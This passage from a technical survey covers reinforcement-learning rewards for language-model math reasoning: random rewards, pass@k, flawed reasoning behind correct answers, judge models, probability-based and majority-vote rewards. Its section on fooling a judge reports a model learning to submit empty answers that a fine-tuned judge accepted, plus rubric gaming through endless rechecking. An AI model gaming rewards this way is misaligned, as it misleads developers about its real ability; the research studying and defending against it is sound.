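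Chen and colleagues favor the strength of the model as the explanation. They got gains from coin tosses with QwQ-32B and with a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but not comparable ones with the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Their argument counts how much reward goes astray. If $n_c$ of $G$ solutions are correct, coin tosses cost the correct solutions, compared with true rewards, an expected total advantage (before dividing by the standard deviation) of

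$$\frac{n_c\,(G - n_c)}{G}.$$

With 16 solutions, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if either fourteen or two are. But true rewards would have given the correct solutions a total equal to this loss, so coin tosses leave them with zero on average, however strong the model is. The formula helps explain why coin tosses disturb a strong model less than a middling one, but not why they would improve it. The distilled Llama doesn't rule out contamination, since Chen and colleagues say that both its base model and its teacher show signs of it on MATH-500.

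The newest experiments suggest that neither contamination nor current accuracy is enough to explain the gains from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested published checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its training, on newly generated arithmetic word problems. At the end of pretraining on general text, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. True rewards added 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added only 4.3. Slightly later, after the developers had begun training on more selective, task-focused data, the model started at 13.5% and random rewards added 26.8 points.

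Mao and colleagues then trained both checkpoints on identical solutions with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint gained an average of 13.7 points from solutions it had written and 4.5 from solutions the earlier checkpoint had written. On the same two sets, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 and 0.6. Since both had learned from the same texts, the difference had to come from the models. In another test, they replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, and the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model apparently already had a skill that it didn't apply reliably, and training on anything that looked like mathematics sometimes made it show up more consistently.

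The gains were inconsistent. The average gain of 26.8 points came mostly from four of eight runs. Across twelve checkpoints from the later stage, average changes ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three exceeded 10. Picking the best run also requires an answer key, so a developer without one couldn't get the 68.5% result. The test problems were new, but the model may have become familiar with their type through the task-focused data.

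Gupta and Joshi regard the mechanism as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Whatever the mechanism, a gain by a Qwen2.5 model on a benchmark older than the model is weak evidence that a new reward works. Gupta and Joshi recommend also training with random rewards and format rewards, and testing several model families on newer problems. True rewards still did far better than random ones on AIME 2025, on Wu and colleagues' arithmetic and with OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining.

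### Does training add ability or only consistency?

Even if true rewards caused a gain, they may have taught the model nothing new. The model may already have been able to find every solution, and now finds some of them more often. This effect, called sharpening, concentrates the model's probability on outputs it already favored.

The main evidence for this view is how pass@k changes with the number of samples $k$. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared many open models before and after RLVR. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trained models in this comparison scored higher at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model already contains all the correct reasoning paths, and that training makes sampling more efficient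 but narrows what the model can solve.

A made-up test with two problems shows how the curves can cross. The base model solves the first problem 50% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to 0%.

| Samples per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 51% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

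GRPO could easily cause such a change. With eight samples, 85% of groups on the second problem contain no correct solution and give no signal. Training on the first problem makes the model favor whatever works there, even if the second requires a different method.

Whether a solution was "already present" in a model depends on the number of samples $k$ one allows. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, including correct proofs of theorems it has no practical chance of proving. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy on single steps from 60% to 95%, and a solution fails if any step fails. The success rate on a ten-step problem rises from 0.6% to 60%, and with a large $k$ the problem would have counted as solved before training. The same improvement in single-step accuracy raises the success rate on a twenty-step problem from about 1 in 27,000 to 36%, which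 most people would call a new ability.

Wu and colleagues' arithmetic results are consistent with this. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exceeded the best score the untrained model reached in 16 attempts. They attribute this to the model learning to extend its single-step accuracy to longer calculations. However, 16 is a small $k$, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct didn't pass the same mark.

Wen and colleagues object to pass@k because it counts lucky answers. A model guessing at random on AIME would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts with probability $1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 0.64$. They propose CoT-pass@k, which counts a sample as a success only if both its answer and its chain of thought (the written reasoning before the answer) are correct. In the earlier path problem, two of eight solutions ended in the right answer, so pass@4 was about 0.79. If only one of those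 two had valid reasoning, CoT-pass@4 would be 0.5.

They used this measure to compare Qwen2.5-32B before and after training with DAPO. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and they checked its reliability by hand. The trained model now scored higher at every $k$ up to 1,024. This result depends heavily on the judge, which accepted a solution only if it rated the reasoning complete as well as correct, so a base model that leaves out steps could lose points for its style of writing.

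Wen and colleagues also offer a reason why a reward for answers should improve reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that valid reasoning ends in the right answer, $\beta$ the same probability for flawed reasoning, and $p$ the share of solutions with valid reasoning. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma} \quad\text{for valid reasoning,} \qquad -\frac{p\,(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma} \quad\text{for flawed reasoning,}$$

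where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, training favors valid reasoning on average.

This restates the previous section's result about noisy checkers. The answer check is an imperfect test of reasoning, with a false positive rate of $\beta$ and a false negative rate of $1-\alpha$, so $J = \alpha - \beta$. The same weakness applies, because the theorem is about the average flawed solution and some shortcuts reach the right answer nearly every time. Training rewards those shortcuts as much as valid reasoning, and a model can learn to repeat them.

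Later work has shifted the debate to what the base model needs before training starts. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, used a simplified setting to study when RLVR succeeds, and found that the base model must already give the wanted behavior enough probability. This agrees with Yue and colleagues that training needs some existing ability to build on, but it doesn't mean that training can't take a model beyond what the base model could do. Mao and colleagues found that models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much they learn from training. Two OLMo checkpoints both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems, but after the same training with true rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other 55%.

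The pass@k results are good evidence that RLVR can reduce the variety of a model's solutions, which matters to anyone who samples many solutions and picks out the correct one. They don't show that RLVR never adds ability. Wen and colleagues cite other work in which pass@k improved even at $k$ up to 1,024. They found with their own measure that the trained model finds valid solutions to more problems within a fixed number of attempts, but this can't rule out that the base model would eventually have found them too.

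### Correct answers from wrong steps

How bad can the reasoning behind a correct answer be? Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, print a model's solution to the following olympiad problem. Find all pairs of functions $f$ and $g$, from the positive integers to the positive integers, such that for every $n$

$$f(n+1) + 1 = g(n+1) + g^{f(n)}(n) + f^{g(n)+1}(n).$$

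Here $f^k(n)$ means applying $f$ to $n$ $k$ times. The only such pair is $f(n) = n$ and $g(n) = 1$. Proving that no other pair works is harder than checking this one, which takes one line because both sides equal $n + 2$.

The model tries two other pairs, which fail at $n = 1$. It then proposes the correct pair without explanation and checks it only at $n = 1$. To rule out other solutions, it sets $g(n) = 1$, substitutes $f(n) = n$ again, misreads $f^2(n)$ as $n^2$, and arrives at $n^2 + 1 = n + 1$. This is false for every $n$ above 1, so if the algebra were right, it would refute the model's answer. The model instead concludes that its answer is the only solution, and an exact-match reward gives the response a score of 1.

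Mang and colleagues had four annotators examine correct answers with flawed reasoning from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on final answers. They sorted the flaws into six types.

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Divides by $x$ without checking that it isn't 0, and the solution happens to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
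| Generalizing from a few cases | Tests $n = 1, 2, 3$ and declares a rule for all $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes $x = 1003$ after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
| Harmless error | Finds $x = -5$ instead of 5, but the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | 15 |

These aren't equally serious. A teacher might take off one point for an unchecked condition, but a miracle step leaves no argument to mark.

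To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. They think the model partly memorized answers in pretraining and jumps to them when its derivation fails. Contamination is a plausible source, since the test problems included MATH-500 and AIME 2024, and Wu and colleagues found signs of memorization in Qwen3 as well as Qwen2.5. But 64 candidates is a long list, so the test can't distinguish exact memorization from an ability to guess likely answers.

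Leading models can also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions on which the small model's correct answers had all rested on flawed reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. GPT-5 used flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, and o4-mini in 12 of 25. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary problems, because the team picked questions that lend themselves to shortcuts.

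Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a more typical sample in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*. They judged every step of about 1,000 random solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to problems from the DAPO training set.

| Final answer | All steps correct | At least one wrong step | Share of steps that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 194 solutions | 194 solutions | 18.2% |
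| Wrong | 18 solutions | 591 solutions | 50.1% |

Half of the solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step, and ordinary GRPO would have reinforced all 350 of those wrong steps. It would also have penalized the 1,622 correct steps in solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Some of the wrong steps may have been harmless, since a model can make a mistake and then correct it.

The same counts support Wen and colleagues' assumption. Solutions with only correct steps reached the right answer 92% of the time (194 of 212), and those with a wrong step did so 25% of the time (194 of 785). The difference, $\alpha - \beta$, is about 0.67, so the answer is a fairly good guide to the reasoning on average. The difference is probably smaller for any single problem, because easy problems produce both sound steps and correct answers, and pooling them with harder ones strengthens the link.

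Tests that require proofs make the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning more visible, because a correct conclusion earns little without an argument. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) gave models problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full written proofs, and found that models with strong results on final-answer contests did poorly. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reported a similar gap. Final-answer scores are therefore not a substitute for testing whether a model can write proofs. The models may still have learned more than shortcuts, since writing a complete proof is harder than finding an answer and an exact-match reward doesn't require a proof. Developers have since trained models on graded proofs, so the 2025 scores don't indicate how well current models write them.

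### Rewarding the steps as well

One way to avoid giving flawed reasoning the full reward is to change what the reward measures. Mang and colleagues trained a model to score whole solutions against a rubric written for each problem, and used its scores as the reward. Miracle steps became 71% less common than with a reward for answers alone.

They also measured the share of AIME 2024 problems that each model solved with valid reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts. It was 26.7% for the answer-trained model and 62.6% for the model trained with rubric rewards. Under ordinary pass@1024, which ignores the reasoning, the models scored about 58% and 84%. The answer-trained model therefore never produced a sound solution to more than half of the problems it seemed able to solve, which supports Wen and colleagues' complaint about pass@k. Even with rubric rewards, the two measures differed by 21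 points.

A single rubric score still applies to the whole solution, so good and bad steps rise or fall together. Xie and colleagues instead have a judge model assign each item of the rubric to a particular step. Items can credit standard reasoning, penalize a known mistake or give a bonus for an unusually good idea. The method compares each step's score with the scores of the same-numbered step in other solutions to the problem, and adds the result to the ordinary advantage:

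$$\hat A_{\text{step}} = A_{\text{answer}} + \frac{d - \mathrm{mean}(d)}{\mathrm{std}(d)},$$

where $d$ is the step's rubric score.

Suppose a step scores one standard deviation below average. If seven of eight solutions are correct, including the one containing this step, the correct answer contributes about +0.38 and the step ends up at −0.62, so training makes it less likely. If only two of the eight are correct, the answer contributes +1.73 and the step ends up at +0.73, so training makes it more likely. The method therefore corrects bad steps best on problems the model usually solves. Comparing steps by number is also crude, because the third step of one solution may be unrelated to the third step of another.

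Xie and colleagues compared this with a method that gives one rubric score to the whole solution. On AIME 2025, the share of solutions with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by 3.57 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. By their count, every solution from the new method that reached a correct answer on AIME 2025 had no wrong steps. That result is surprisingly clean, and its reliability depends on how accurately the steps were judged.

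Rubrics also create new ways for the model to exploit the reward. When the rubric gave one score for the whole solution, the model got stuck rewriting and rechecking steps in 48.1% of attempts on AIME 2025, often without finishing, because the rubric rewarded visible effort. Scoring individual steps reduced this to 26.5%.

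## What can replace matching when a correct answer can be written in many ways?

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correct answer that a rule-based checker rejected. The problem asks for β, given that α and β are acute angles with $\sin\alpha = \sqrt5/5$ and $\sin(\alpha-\beta) = -\sqrt{10}/10$. The reference answer is π/4. A model that works in degrees writes 45°, which is the same angle, but a checker that strips the degree sign compares 45 with about 0.785 and returns 0.

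A programmer could add a rule for degrees, but the next rejected answer will need a different one. In another of their examples, the reference is the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{4}$ and the model writes $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. In chemistry, one answer may be "NaCl" and the other "sodium chloride". On a set of general science questions, three common checkers recognized only 35% to 58% of the correct answers.

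A second language model can compare the answer from the model in training with the reference answer. Another option is to skip the comparison and measure the probability that the model in training assigns to the reference answer after it has written its reasoning.

### Judge models

A judge model receives the reference answer and the trained model's answer, usually with the question, and its verdict becomes a reward of 1 or 0. For the angle problem, a small reasoning model used as a judge multiplies 45 by π/180, gets π/4 and accepts the answer, without anyone having to write a rule for degrees.

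Any capable language model can do this with a suitable prompt, but several teams have trained smaller models for the task. *General-Reasoner* (2025) replaces rules with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that reasons before it gives a verdict, so that training can use questions from many subjects. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the *xVerify* judges, which give a verdict immediately. The team collected answers from 19 models to questions from 24 data sets, had GPT-4o label each answer twice, and had people check the difficult cases. They also rewrote many answers in equivalent forms, which brought the training set to 43,204 examples.

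They then compared judges with rule-based checkers. On the mathematics questions, the share of correct verdicts was as follows.

| Method | Familiar data sets | New data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| CompassJudger, 7B | 58.9% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 94.8% |
| xVerify, 0.5B | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| xVerify, 7B | 96.4% | 94.9% |

CompassJudger, an earlier language model trained to grade responses in general, did much worse than the rules, so using a language model as the judge doesn't guarantee better verdicts. GPT-4o was accurate but cost $13.09 for 6,122 verdicts. At that price, judging the 8,192 solutions in one of Huang and colleagues' training steps would cost about $17.50, and hundreds of steps would cost thousands of dollars. This cost is the main reason to train a small judge.

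Judges can be less accurate on harder material. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested them on 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Given only the extracted answer and almost no room to reason, a 9-billion-parameter xVerify model was 96.5% accurate in chemistry but 89.1% accurate overall. If the four subjects count equally, its accuracy in mathematics was about 79%. Specialized judges were generally more accurate than general models but missed more correct answers, while general models were more likely to accept wrong ones.

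A judge can also be less accurate than a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement on MATH-500 in which a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so $J \approx 0.50$. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, so $J \approx 0.90$.

### Rules first, then a judge

Rules almost never accept a wrong answer, so a judge needs to check only the answers the rules reject, such as 45° for π/4. *TinyV* used its small model in this kind of hybrid design.

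Huang and colleagues measured what this adds. They sampled solutions to problems from four training sets and used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, after finding that these agreed closely with people's on 1,000 examples. Against that standard they measured precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on one of the sets, DeepScaleR, and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics tests.

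| Reward | Precision | Recall | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0% |
| Math-Verify, then an untrained judge | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3% |
| Math-Verify, then the same judge after fine-tuning | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6% |
| Math-Verify, then the *General-Reasoner* judge | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0% |

The untrained judge was a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. By itself it recognized only 77.4% of correct answers, partly because it overthought easy comparisons. It was useful when run after the rules, although it added 25.7% to the training time. The 2.3-point gain in accuracy didn't shrink with longer training.

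Rule-based checkers missed more correct answers when stronger models wrote the solutions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only stronger models can solve, because the answers to those problems tend to be more complicated. A checker that works well for a weak model may therefore need replacing as the model improves.

### How a model learned to fool a judge

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the judge in the third row of the table on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts, and its recall improved. But about 450 steps into training a model with this judge, the reward shot up, while GPT-4o's verdicts on samples from the same run showed that true accuracy was falling steeply. The model had learned to submit answers with no mathematical content, which the judge accepted.

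The hybrid design did not protect against this. An empty or meaningless answer fails the rule-based check, so it goes to the judge, and if the judge wrongly accepts it, it earns the full reward.

The same fine-tuned judge hurt results more on other data. On a harder mathematics set, the model trained with it scored 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for training with rules alone. On a science test, the model scored 35.9%, slightly below its 36.4% before training. Training with rules alone raised that score to 41.4%, and training with the *General-Reasoner* judge raised it to 45.0%.

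Huang and colleagues then tested many judges with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers to 471 problems. Fine-tuning had made their own judge easier to fool. Larger models were usually harder to fool, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics still accepted 12.0% of these answers on average, compared with 1.2% for a general model of the same size. The xVerify models almost never accepted them. One likely reason is that they give a verdict immediately, whereas a judge that writes out its reasoning can be misled along the way by the text it is judging.

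They tested this in training with a 3-billion-parameter xVerify model behind the rules. The reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 21.7%, at least as high as with any other judge. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single run with one fairly weak model. The model in training also didn't exploit the untrained judge in the table, even though the direct tests often fooled that judge. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak to find the flaw.

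A team can also train a judge on known exploits. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this reduced the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had happened with the original judge. A new search still found answers that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

### Why a more accurate judge often adds little

On DeepScaleR, the *General-Reasoner* judge recognized 80% of the correct answers that rules had rejected, compared with 50% for the untrained judge, and it accepted fewer wrong answers. Yet the models trained with the two judges scored 57.0% and 57.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gupta and Joshi report a similar result for xVerify, which improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used as a reward.

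This is partly because Math-Verify already recognized 93.5% of the correct answers on DeepScaleR, so even a perfect judge could strengthen the average training signal by only about 7%. The model can also learn to avoid some false negatives, for example by writing π/4 instead of 45°. A judge helps most on problems where rule-based matching rarely recognizes a correct answer.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares Math-Verify with 13 judges on 168 answers that are difficult to match, then trains models with both kinds of reward. A strong judge mattered much more when the training answers were hard to verify than on DeepScaleR, where many answers are plain numbers from competitions.

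The other reason is that a static test uses ordinary answers. A mistake that a checker rarely makes before training can do great harm once the model learns to trigger it, as with the flawed checkers in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

Static accuracy is still a reasonable way to rule out bad judges, though it works poorly for choosing among good ones. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

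### Using the probability of the reference answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, get rid of the checker altogether. Their method, VeriFree, lets the model write its reasoning $z$ about a problem $x$, then puts the reference answer $a^*$ where the model's own answer would go. The reward is the probability that the model gives to that answer:

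$$r = p(a^* \mid x, z).$$

If only one string counts as correct, this reward has the same expected value as exact match. With exact match, the model samples an answer $a$ after its reasoning and earns 1 if $a = a^*$. Averaging over the answers it might sample gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\sum_a p(a \mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}\{a=a^*\}\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[p(a^* \mid x,z)\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{a=a^*\}$ is 1 when the strings are identical and 0 otherwise. Every term in the sum is zero except the one for $a^*$.

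The probability is also a less noisy reward. If the model would write π/4 with probability 0.3 after a given piece of reasoning, exact match returns 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree returns 0.3 every time.

The gradient of the expected reward has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[p(a^* \mid x,z)\bigl(\nabla\log p(z \mid x) + \nabla\log p(a^* \mid x,z)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

One part of the training update makes the reasoning more likely, and the other makes the reference answer more likely after that reasoning. Both parts are weighted by the probability of the reference answer given the reasoning, so reasoning that leads away from that answer has little effect. In practice, the method compares each piece of reasoning with the others for the same problem, much as GRPO does.

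Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects and compared VeriFree with a reward from the *General-Reasoner* judge. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the judge, up from 59.8% before training. The smaller models did about equally well with either reward. The comparison is imperfect because the judge's reward also penalized bad formatting and answers longer or shorter than the reference. A multiple-choice test also can't show whether a model has trouble with equivalent answers.

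### When two strings are correct

In the angle problem, VeriFree gives credit for π/4 but none for 45°. Suppose the model writes three pieces of reasoning. Two are sound, one in radians and one in degrees. The third omits the condition that β is acute and mostly leads to 3π/4. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Reasoning | Probability of π/4 | Probability of 45° | Chance of a correct answer | VeriFree advantage | Average advantage with a perfect judge |
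|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, in radians | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.75 | +0.35 |
| Sound, in degrees | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.95 | −0.45 | +0.35 |
| Forgets that β is acute | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.30 | −0.70 |

Each advantage is the reward minus the average of the other two rewards. VeriFree penalizes the sound reasoning that uses degrees more than the faulty reasoning, because the faulty reasoning is more likely to end in the exact string π/4. A checker that compared strings would have the same effect on average. Gupta and Joshi describe this as replacing a judge's false positives with exact match's false negatives.

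A model that is marked wrong for answering in degrees can learn to work in radians and then lose nothing. It can't adapt so easily if the answer key switches between the two without warning. Adding up the probabilities of all equivalent strings would solve the problem, but someone would have to list them. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers that models had found for a set of mathematics problems, accuracy improved only slightly.

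### Longer answers

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a reward of only 0.12. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens, which excludes many of the long answers that are hardest to match by rule.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the average of the token probabilities instead of the product. For three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.0063 and the average is 0.54. Raising the first probability to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the average only to 0.55. One unexpected word, such as a synonym, therefore lowers the average much less than it lowers the product.

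But the average no longer equals exact match in expectation, and it can give faulty reasoning too much credit. Suppose π/4 takes five tokens in LaTeX. After the sound reasoning in degrees, the first token has a probability of 0.1 and the other four are nearly certain once it is in place, so the average is 0.82. After the faulty reasoning, the fraction command has a probability of 0.95, π has 0.21 because the model puts most of the remaining probability on a 3, and the other three tokens are nearly certain, so the average is 0.83. The average now gives plenty of credit to both the sound reasoning in degrees and the faulty reasoning.

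To reward only what the reasoning contributes, Yu and colleagues also subtract the score that the reference answer gets without reasoning, and set negative results to zero. The subtracted score is the same for every solution to a problem, so it cancels out when the method compares solutions within a group. Any benefit must come from setting negative results to zero, which treats all unhelpful reasoning alike.

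On their training data, which included longer answers, averaging worked much better than taking the product. Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.4% on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, before training. Training with the average raised its score to 55.4%, while training with the product lowered it to 33.5%.

JEPO, the method Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, uses the logarithm of the probability. A thousand tokens with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of about $10^{-46}$, but its natural logarithm is about −105, which a computer can handle easily. JEPO can therefore train on reference answers the length of a written proof.

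The logarithm changes what the model optimizes. By Jensen's inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_z[\log p(a^* \mid x,z)] \le \log \mathbb{E}_z[p(a^* \mid x,z)],$$

so the average logarithm is a lower bound on the logarithm of the quantity that VeriFree maximizes. In the angle example, the average of the logarithms of 0.90, 0.10 and 0.20 is −1.34, while the logarithm of their average is −0.92. Tang and colleagues narrow this gap by averaging the probabilities of several pieces of reasoning before taking the logarithm.

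Zhou and colleagues object that JEPO trains the model to write the reference answer with full weight, however bad the reasoning was. After the faulty reasoning about β, it would still train the model to write π/4, which could teach it to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. VeriFree would give that training a weight of only 0.2. But Tang and colleagues report that JEPO matched exact-match rewards on ordinary mathematics problems and did better on a mixed set where only some of the data could be scored by rules. For proofs, it raised the probability of the reference proofs more than plain fine-tuning did, but that doesn't test whether the model's own proofs are valid.

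### Choosing between them

| | Rules, then a judge | Probability of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A second model to store and run | One extra pass through the model being trained |
| Typical error | Accepts some wrong answers, which the model may learn to produce | Gives too little credit to correct answers in another form |
| What it needs | A reference answer and a judge that is hard to fool | A reference answer in a predictable form, and access to token probabilities |

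The experiments don't show a clear winner. Across seven reasoning tests, Yu and colleagues' method averaged 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for rules, 52.0% for *General-Reasoner* and 49.4% for VeriFree. Zhou and colleagues had found VeriFree as good as the judge or better. Each team's method came out ahead in its own comparison, and the comparisons used different models, data and prompts.

Yu and colleagues also had people mark answers to 50 mathematics and 50 general questions, then calculated how often each reward ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. In mathematics, the rules did so 95% of the time and the *General-Reasoner* judge 92%. On general questions, the rules fell to 61% and the judge to 69%, while the reward based on average token probability ranked them correctly about 90% of the time. The sample was small, and the model that wrote the answers wasn't being trained on any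 of these rewards, so the comparison doesn't test whether a model could exploit them.

For ordinary mathematics answers, rules are therefore still a sensible first step, and sometimes a more specific question makes the other methods unnecessary. For example, asking for β in radians would have fixed the original problem. A judge is more useful when nobody can specify the form of the answer in advance, as with a condition stated in words. If the judge is too easy to fool, the probability reward avoids that risk but produces more false negatives. None of these methods can correct a wrong reference answer. If the key wrongly gave β as π/3, a good judge would reject both 45° and π/4, and VeriFree would train the model to write π/3.

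## Can a model's most common answer stand in for the answer key?

Many problems have a short, definite answer that nobody has written down, but a model can still attempt each one many times. Its correct solutions all reach the same answer, while its mistakes tend to produce different ones, so the most common answer is often right even when most attempts are wrong. The majority-vote reward uses that answer as a pseudo-label, giving 1 to each solution that agrees with it and 0 to the rest.

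### From one round of voting to a reward

The idea began as a way to choose texts for fine-tuning. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) uses the STaR loop but replaces the answer key with a vote among the model's own answers. In its example, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees and tips 20%. Two of the model's three solutions give a total of $108, while the third leaves out the appetizer and gives $96. Since $108 is the most common answer, the two solutions that reach it become training text and the third is discarded.

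The team sampled 32 solutions per question from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, and fine-tuned it on the solutions that reached the most common answer for each question. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, with both scores measured by taking the most common answer from multiple samples. The team found that answers with a larger share of the votes were more likely to be correct, so when the most common answer was wrong, it tended to contribute fewer solutions to the training text.

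All of these votes came from the original model. In 2025, two teams moved the vote inside reinforcement learning, where the model votes again at every step:

1. Sample $N$ solutions $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to each problem in a batch from the current model.
2. Extract the final answers and find the most common one, $\tilde a$.
3. Give each solution a reward of 1 if its answer is $\tilde a$ and 0 otherwise.
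4. Compute advantages, update the model, and start again with new problems and new votes.

In symbols,

$$\tilde a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{ans}(y_i) = a\}, \qquad r(x, y_i) = \mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{ans}(y_i) = \tilde a\}.$$

In majority voting, the winning answer doesn't need more than half the votes. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote among 64 solutions will almost always be right. When the vote is right, the rewards are identical to those from an answer key. If the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, sampling more solutions makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

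The method still needs an answer checker to decide which answers are equivalent. If three solutions end in 1/2, three in 0.5 and four in 1/3, a program that compares strings will choose 1/3, even though 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer and have six votes between them.

*TTRL* (Test-Time Reinforcement Learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes 64 votes per problem, then trains on 32 of the solutions to save computing time. Self-Rewarded Training, the version in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), takes 32 votes, counts only solutions with a readable answer, and trains on all 32.

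### Practicing on the test

Zuo and colleagues trained on the test problems, without the answers. They trained a separate copy of the model for each benchmark, and made 80 passes through the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The scores therefore measure how well a model does on problems it was already trained on.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
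| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 1.9 → 2.5 | 16.3 → 22.9 | 42.3 → 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 |

The first model's gain on AIME amounts to about eight more problems out of 30. Some of it may have little to do with the vote, since the same model gained 10.2 points on AIME 2024 from coin-toss rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments. The Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek results are better evidence. All of these models improved on the two easier tests, but Mistral-Nemo and DeepSeek-Math could solve almost nothing on AIME and got little or no benefit there, presumably because their votes were nearly always wrong. (Shao and colleagues found that training on majority answers mostly failed outside the Qwen family, so the gains evidently depend on the setup.)

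Another experiment by Zuo and colleagues suggests that training on the vote helped partly by teaching models to finish their answers. They split MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each one. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 22.3% of the hardest, so difficulty can't have been the main reason it failed. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and the limit was 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy was 71.2%. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only to 39.2%.

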